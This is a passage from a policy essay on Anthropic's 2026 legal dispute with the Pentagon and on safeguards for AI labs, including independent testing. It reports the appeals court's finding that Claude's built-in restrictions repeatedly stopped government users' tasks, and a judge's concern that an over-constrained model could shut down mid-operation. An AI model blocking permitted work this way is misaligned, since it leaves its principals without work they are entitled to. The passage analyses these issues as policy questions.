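| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | April 8: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

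In California, Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Anthropic had kept the same two exclusions for two years while the Pentagon gave it a security clearance and praised its work. Officials did not mention a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press, and in his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. She stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose its AI supplier.

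The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) summarizes their reasoning. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk because Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users' tasks. They found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term he considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.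 They also thought that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Katsas took the danger to soldiers seriously, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and make an operation fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

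The two courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted, but their rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Lin struck down the order to every agency and the ban on all business with contractors. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build or run for it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three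 major cases, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Elon Musk's xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions, according to the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within about a day of Hegseth's post. It said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

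The first two sound like the exclusions that Anthropic had just lost its contract over. But in the contract language OpenAI published, the limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," and Hegseth can rewrite department policy. The surveillance clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which, as Lawfare notes, could allow monitoring with a few constraints. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the published wording supports some of his criticism.

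The difference may be smaller in practice. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its stricter wording also depended on the Pentagon's honesty. That wording would have mattered most if someone inside the government had reported a violation, because Anthropic could then have cited a clause that Hegseth could not change alone.

A group of employees from rival labs OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, writing for themselves and not for their employers. Technology trade associations whose members compete with Anthropic for government work also supported it. The associations told the California court they feared the government could treat their members the same way.

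### Pressure that does not depend on the contract

The ban on contractors did more immediate harm than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Before Lin blocked the ban in March, contractors had begun looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, although the FDA has nothing to do with weapons.

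A ban that covers only military work can also cost Anthropic civilian revenue. Suppose an engineering firm pays Anthropic $10 million a year and does a tenth of its work for the military. The ban should cost Anthropic $1 million a year, but the firm would have to show that nothing its other engineers made with Claude had ended up in a military product. It may find it easier to cancel the whole contract. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

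The government has less leverage over an AI lab through security clearances than it had over RAND in 1971. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, so losing that clearance would seriously set back the company's classified work. But Anthropic could still sell Claude to banks and software firms, whereas RAND would have lost most of its research without its clearance.

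Export policy can do much more damage. In June 2026 the government used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to block access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the action rushed and legally dubious, partly because it stopped Americans in the United States from using an American product. The interruption was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer model, Fable 5.2. The order may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but it cut off paying customers who had no connection to the military. The government also controls exports of advanced AI chips, which affects where labs can find computing capacity abroad.

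Anthropic's reputation was another weak point because the company was preparing to sell stock to the public. It warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks listed in its October filing included the Pentagon, Amodei's own reputation and human extinction. Companies list even remote risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show how likely or how large the losses are.

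It is hard to say how much the dispute has cost Anthropic. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters, yet its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and Lin's ruling blocked the broadest measures for much of that time. The evidence so far shows that the government could frighten Anthropic's customers within days, but doesn't show that it could stop the company from growing.

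Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports that month said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. The administration was still divided in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

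In 1962 the Air Force gave in to RAND because it thought the only alternative was to shut RAND down. Hegseth had other suppliers and was willing to lose Claude, but within two months other officials were seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos.

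## Whether each safeguard would work in an AI lab

An AI lab cannot simply copy the centers' rules, because it sells a product, answers to investors and competes for customers. A federally funded center sells advice and has given up the right to compete for federal contracts. MITRE calls this ban on competing a "supremely defining" feature of the centers, and thinks most commercial organizations would find such limits incompatible with their business.

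A lab may also understand its product far better than the buyer does. The government's main office for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than 80 minutes at its 2026 rate. A RAND study lays out its reasoning, so an official can dispute or ignore it. A model's behavior is much harder to inspect, and any limits the lab builds in come with the product.

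### A ban on grading its own product

The hardware ban kept an adviser from building or selling the system it advised on. A lab cannot stop selling models, so a ban for labs would have to restrict their advice instead. Under that rule, a company that sells the government a model could not write the standard the model has to meet or run the tests that decide whether the government accepts it. It could still test its models for its own purposes.

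Such a ban addresses the lab's commercial interest in the result. Suppose a lab offers the Army a translation model that scores 96 percent on the lab's own test. If the test used clear recordings and the Army needs to translate noisy radio traffic, the model might score only 80 percent on that traffic. The engineers may have been honest and used the recordings they had.

The government has started to build some of its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, in which developers can submit models for testing on data that was unavailable during training. Labs that take part can't tune their models to the questions, but participation is voluntary.

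The drawback of the ban is that outsiders may test the model badly. Open Philanthropy notes that a model's performance depends on how people prompt it, what tools they connect to it and whether they train it further. A lab's own engineers know these methods best, so an outside tester could miss a dangerous ability that the engineers would have found.

The outsider may also have business interests. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator, according to the company's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*. Scale also sold training data to AI developers, which gave it a reason not to offend them. There is no sign that it shaded a result, but a nonprofit with no such customers would not have had this conflict of interest.

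### A right to decline work

RAND's 1946 agreement let it turn down requests that did not suit its staff. A lab could ask an agency for a contract clause that let the lab refuse a new use without losing its existing business. The clause might give the lab ten days to answer and require it to keep the existing service running for six months while the agency found another supplier.

RAND's right to decline work covered only new studies, whereas Anthropic wanted to limit how the military used a model that the military already had. A commander would more easily accept a right to decline new work, because any argument would happen before the work was delivered.

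New work is hard to define, though, because one model can do thousands of tasks. An analyst might use it to summarize reports on Monday and to rank targets on Tuesday, under the same contract. The parties could list the permitted uses, but a lab that cannot see classified work would have to trust the customer to follow the list.

The clause would cost the lab sales, since a competitor could accept the work it declined. For now the Pentagon probably would not agree to it, because Hegseth's January 2026 order requires "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. A lab with three close competitors also has much less bargaining power than RAND had in 1962, when it could insist on its terms because the Air Force saw no replacement for it.

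### A cap on revenue from one government

A lab could promise never to take more than a fixed share of its revenue from any one government. The table compares a 5 percent cap with a Pentagon contract worth $100 million a year. The first two labs are hypothetical.

| Lab | Yearly revenue | Most it could accept | The contract's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab | $500 million | $25 million | 20% |
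| Medium-sized lab | $2 billion | $100 million | 5% |
| Anthropic at its 2025 rate | $5.6 billion | $280 million | 1.8% |
| Anthropic at its 2026 rate | $68 billion | $3.4 billion | 0.15% |

The cap would hardly affect Anthropic, but the small lab would have to turn down three-quarters of the contract. Small labs are the most likely to become dependent on the military, so the cap would restrain the right companies. It would also help the largest labs keep the government's business for themselves.

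A cap also causes a problem when revenue falls. If Anthropic's yearly revenue dropped from $68 billion to $40 billion, its limit would drop from $3.4 billion to $2 billion, and it might have to give up government work just as it was losing other customers. Basing the limit on average revenue over three years would reduce the problem.

The lab would have to count all of a government's agencies as one customer, since RAND's three Pentagon centers gave it little protection from the secretary of defense. It should also count sales through defense contractors. Suppose a lab the size of Anthropic sold the Pentagon $200 million of services directly and another $4 billion through contractors. The Pentagon's share would be 0.3 percent if the lab counted only direct sales, but 6.2 percent if it counted both, which is above the cap.

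Savings could protect a lab too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the documents for Anthropic's stock offering, puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. That would replace $3.4 billion a year for decades. A research center, by contrast, needs its sponsor's agreement to build up any savings. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so the cash is not really available for this purpose.

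Neither a cap nor savings would stop a government from using its other powers. An export order can cut off a lab's foreign customers even if the lab earns nothing from the military.

### A separate subsidiary for government work

A lab could move its government business into a subsidiary with its own board, offices and security-cleared staff. The separation would help keep military secrets and competitors' confidential data away from the people who sell to ordinary customers. Directors who owned none of the lab's stock might also give less weight to the share price when judging a contract.

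The arrangement could make sponsor dependence worse. A $200 million contract is 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but it would be all the revenue of a subsidiary with no other customer. Its managers would then be in much the same position as Aerospace's. The parent could guarantee their budget for three years, which would cost at most $600 million, less than 1 percent of one year's revenue. The managers could then risk annoying the Pentagon, but they would depend on the parent instead.

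The subsidiary would also get its model from the parent. If the Pentagon objected to a restriction that the parent had trained into the model, the subsidiary's separate board could do little. Space Technology Laboratories had its own board, chaired by a famous general, but its competitors still distrusted it because TRW owned it.

The subsidiary also could not easily become a federally funded center. Federal purchasing rules let a company run one through a separate unit, but MITRE points out that the Pentagon accepts only nonprofit operators.

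### The boards and trusts that labs already have

Some labs have built safeguards into their corporate structure, mainly against the pressure to make money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' interests. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, and they can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors.

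The trust cannot vote directly on a defense contract. Its shares carry no vote on other stockholder matters, and companies seldom ask stockholders to approve a contract. Trustees who objected to one would have to persuade the directors or replace them. In February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, which would have been too little time to do either.

The plan in the filing would also give a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

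Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation may make it easier for the company to refuse military work, but doesn't require it to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that Twitter's directors had to consider Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could turn down a profitable military contract for the public's benefit, but they could also justify accepting it that way, because arming a democracy can plausibly count as a benefit to humanity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly."

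Investors are likely to notice the safeguard's drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's status could lead some of them to value the stock less, especially if another dispute like the one with the Pentagon draws attention to that status. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it spends billions of dollars. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might decide that Anthropic was too slow and too safe.

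OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. Since its 2025 reorganization, its nonprofit foundation has been able to appoint and remove the company's directors, so the foundation would also have to influence a contract through the board. OpenAI announced its deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. It is unclear whether the foundation had any part in that decision.

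Both companies could make these bodies more useful by requiring their approval for contracts that involve weapons or surveillance. MIT's contract committee had a similar power in 1969 and held up the Trident proposal for months. But the trustees would need security clearances from the government to read many of the contracts.

### Rules for staff who advise agencies

Labs' employees also influence the government by advising it. An engineer might help an agency decide what its AI systems should be able to do, and recommend in good faith a feature that only her employer offers. Conflict-of-interest rules could require her to disclose her stock, stay out of decisions that affect her employer, and wait a year before working on a bid to the same agency.

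These rules would be expensive for the people involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. Much of a researcher's wealth may be in company stock, so a rule that made advisers sell it would drive many of them away. An engineer from one of the largest labs who kept the stock and stepped aside whenever it created a conflict of interest could take part in very few decisions about buying AI.

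An agency could draw its advisers from several labs, which would make it harder for any one company to slant the requirements in its favor. But all the labs gain when the government buys more AI, so a panel drawn only from their staff might be too quick to agree that the agency needs a model, even if it was fair about which one to buy.

The general conflict rules also work through contracts, so they would not cover an engineer who gives an official free advice by phone. Agencies that want help choosing a supplier could use a federally funded center instead. According to MITRE, a 2011 policy letter describes such help as closely tied to the government's own functions and subject to special safeguards, and names the centers as suitable for the work.

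### The right to publish

RAND's analysts could usually choose what to study about Vietnam but sometimes had trouble getting the results released. A lab could ask for the right to publish what it learns about its model's failures in government use. The agency would have perhaps 60 days to remove secrets but couldn't block publication.

A lab with the right to publish its findings would still have its own reasons to hide bad ones. If its model often mistook ambulances for military trucks, the lab might keep that from its other customers, who would want to know. The right to publish would do more good if it belonged to an outside tester with no product to sell.

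CAISI shows how easily a tester can lose that right. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. In November, it was still not publishing its research. *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Senator Budd's office wrote that June, praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. A government that promotes American AI has little reason to hide a report that a Chinese model is insecure, so a guaranteed right to publish matters most for unflattering reports about American models.

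Even before the pause, the public learned only what officials chose to release. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not released it the next month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

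Officials have good reasons for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helped break into a computer network could teach others to do it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise based on export controls, which use public measures such as processor speed. The government would publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep its detailed tests classified.

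### A full split

A lab could also spin off its entire military business as an independent company, as MIT did with the Draper Laboratory. The lab would no longer have to answer for military uses of its models, but it would lose its power to limit them. The new company would depend on the military from the start.

A split would be harder for an AI lab than it was for MIT. Draper's engineers took their knowledge of missile guidance with them and could keep designing guidance systems. A company spun off from an AI lab with a copy of the lab's best model would have an outdated product within months. It would then have to train its own models or keep buying new ones from the lab, which would undo much of the separation.

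Testing AI models takes far less computing power than training them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written in about mid-2025, cites an estimate that a secure cluster for evaluating advanced models would need 128 to 512 top-end chips. It compares this with one xAI cluster of 200,000 chips, about 400 times the higher estimate. Separating the people who evaluate models from the labs is therefore much more practical than separating the people who build models for the military.

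### Putting independent judgment outside the labs

The Air Force founded Aerospace so that companies could build missiles while a nonprofit checked their work. The government could do the same for AI by leaving the labs commercial and paying a separate organization to test what they sell.

CAISI already does some of this. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The partnerships gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and planned to test their models in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

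All of these agreements are voluntary, so CAISI needs the labs' goodwill as well as the government's money. In his letter, Senator Budd describes CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for leading American AI companies. That trust gives CAISI access to the labs, but CAISI has a reason to be lenient with a lab that can refuse future tests.

Its position inside the government has also weakened. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months, as The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials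 to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Writers for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that develops science policy, have proposed three ways to strengthen the testing. Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using existing research centers. Another proposal would create a new center at the Department of Commerce, and the third would enlarge CAISI into what one of the federation's policy fellows calls "CAISI+."

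| Proposal | Who would test | Expected cost | Sponsor or owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing centers | MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute | Extra work for centers that already have contracts, staff and secure buildings | Department of Defense |
| National AI Laboratory | A new FFRDC run by a university or nonprofit | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a small version | Department of Commerce |
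| CAISI+ | Government employees | $67 million to $155 million a year, after $155 million to $275 million to set up | Department of Commerce |

Liu was responding to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The order set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers are then asked to give the government those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Liu wants research centers to act as outside assessors, with federal agencies still making the final decision.

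Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not rely on developers for money. That is true of their interests in industry, but less so of their ties to the government. The National Security Agency sponsors one of the centers on Liu's list, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking the judgment of the agency that funds it.

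A center at the Department of Commerce would avoid that problem, and the yearly ban on new Pentagon centers would not apply to it. But the proposed laboratory would promote exports of American AI as well as look for security flaws in it, and a department that wants those exports to grow may not welcome a report that the models are unsafe.

The new laboratory would also have to meet the conditions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, including an unmet need and enough government expertise to judge the work. The original proposal argues that the need is unmet because the existing centers focus on defense, security or using AI for science. Liu's later proposal to use some of those centers makes an unmet need harder to argue. The original proposal relies on CAISI for the expertise, but CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director.

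Setting up a center usually takes 12 to 18 months after the first public notice. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE runs for NIST, took 17 months from its first notice in April 2013 to the award of its contract. The labs would release several generations of models in that time. Liu's plan could start sooner, but unless Congress raised the staff-year ceiling, 100 staff-years of testing would leave 100 fewer for other research.

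Pay would be a problem for any of these bodies. An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service, but the proposal compares a full-sized laboratory with the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person for salaries, computers and everything else, far less than a leading researcher earns at an AI lab. The proposal depends on researchers accepting lower pay in return for the freedom to publish. Some would, but after the pause at CAISI they would wonder how secure that freedom was.

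The testers would also need access to the models. Open Philanthropy warns that outside evaluators' access is already significantly limited and that tighter security will make access harder. Some tests require a complete copy of a model, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The CAISI+ proposal therefore calls for a facility that could withstand attacks by other governments, and says the center could not safely hold such copies without one.

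Evaluators could instead work inside the labs, which would largely solve the problem of access. Amodei has called for this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will do it even if its competitors don't. But evaluators who spend every day with a lab's engineers may come to share their views, so it would matter a great deal who paid the evaluators and who could remove them.

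Congress could require labs to give independent testers access. A proposed law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems. A lab could then no longer punish a critical tester by refusing to cooperate, but the tester would still need funding.

A private nonprofit could do some of the work without a government sponsor. The Frontier Security Institute's *For AI Researchers* offers noncommercial assessments of advanced models for national security officials. The institute is affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The affiliation frees it from the labs' commercial interests, but might lead a lab to suspect it of looking for reasons to be alarmed.

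The CAISI+ proposal best addresses dependence on a sponsor. It would give the center several years of funding in a separate budget line, similar to the arrangement that gave RAND's Arroyo Center some protection from the Army. GAO would review the center after three years, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would judge the rigor of its work. The rules for FFRDCs don't include such an outside judgment of quality. The proposal also suggests that technology companies could share some of the costs, which weakens its case because the companies the center studies would then have leverage over its budget.

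### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Most of these safeguards would help a lab resist the government, and there are good reasons to think a lab should not be able to, at least on questions of how to fight a war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change a law or cut a budget, but neither can remove the head of Anthropic, where the founders control most of the general votes.

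The objection applies even if the current head of a lab has excellent judgment. Another head could use the same protections to stop the military from using a model in a war to defend an ally he disliked, or to demand a change in tax policy in return for continued service. If the military bought models from four labs and each forbade something different, officers would have to plan around four sets of private rules that no legislature had approved.

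This is a strong argument against letting a supplier control how the military uses a model, but a weak one against protecting honest advice and testing. A tester who reports that a targeting system fails in fog leaves the decision with officials and helps them make a better one. RAND had the same kind of independence, in that it informed officials' decisions without making them.

A lab that refuses to supply the government also has no veto as long as the government can buy a similar model elsewhere. Companies often turn down customers, and a defense secretary's wishes do not have the force of law. But if one lab is far ahead of the others, its refusal could deprive the country of something it needs. The government would then have a better claim to override the lab, but the public would also have more reason to want limits that do not depend on one company's moral judgment.

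Congress could set those limits itself. If a law banned certain kinds of surveillance or required human control over certain weapons, a careful lab would not lose contracts to a less careful one, and the people who wrote the rules would have to face voters. Amodei's complaint that existing law did not anticipate AI is an argument for such a law. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on a use that current law allows. That is a reason to tolerate refusals for now, even if they are a poor long-term arrangement.

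The same disagreement affects the testing center. Some people told the Associated Press that bringing CAISI's staff closer to the president could give their work more prominence and perhaps more money. An elected president should be able to decide what to do about a dangerous model, even against the testers' advice. But staff who report to the White House may feel pressure to soften their findings, and a president who relies on altered findings is not really in control. If the center had to send its full results to Congress and the president at the same time, with a classified version where necessary, the president could still overrule the testers, but nobody could quietly change their findings.
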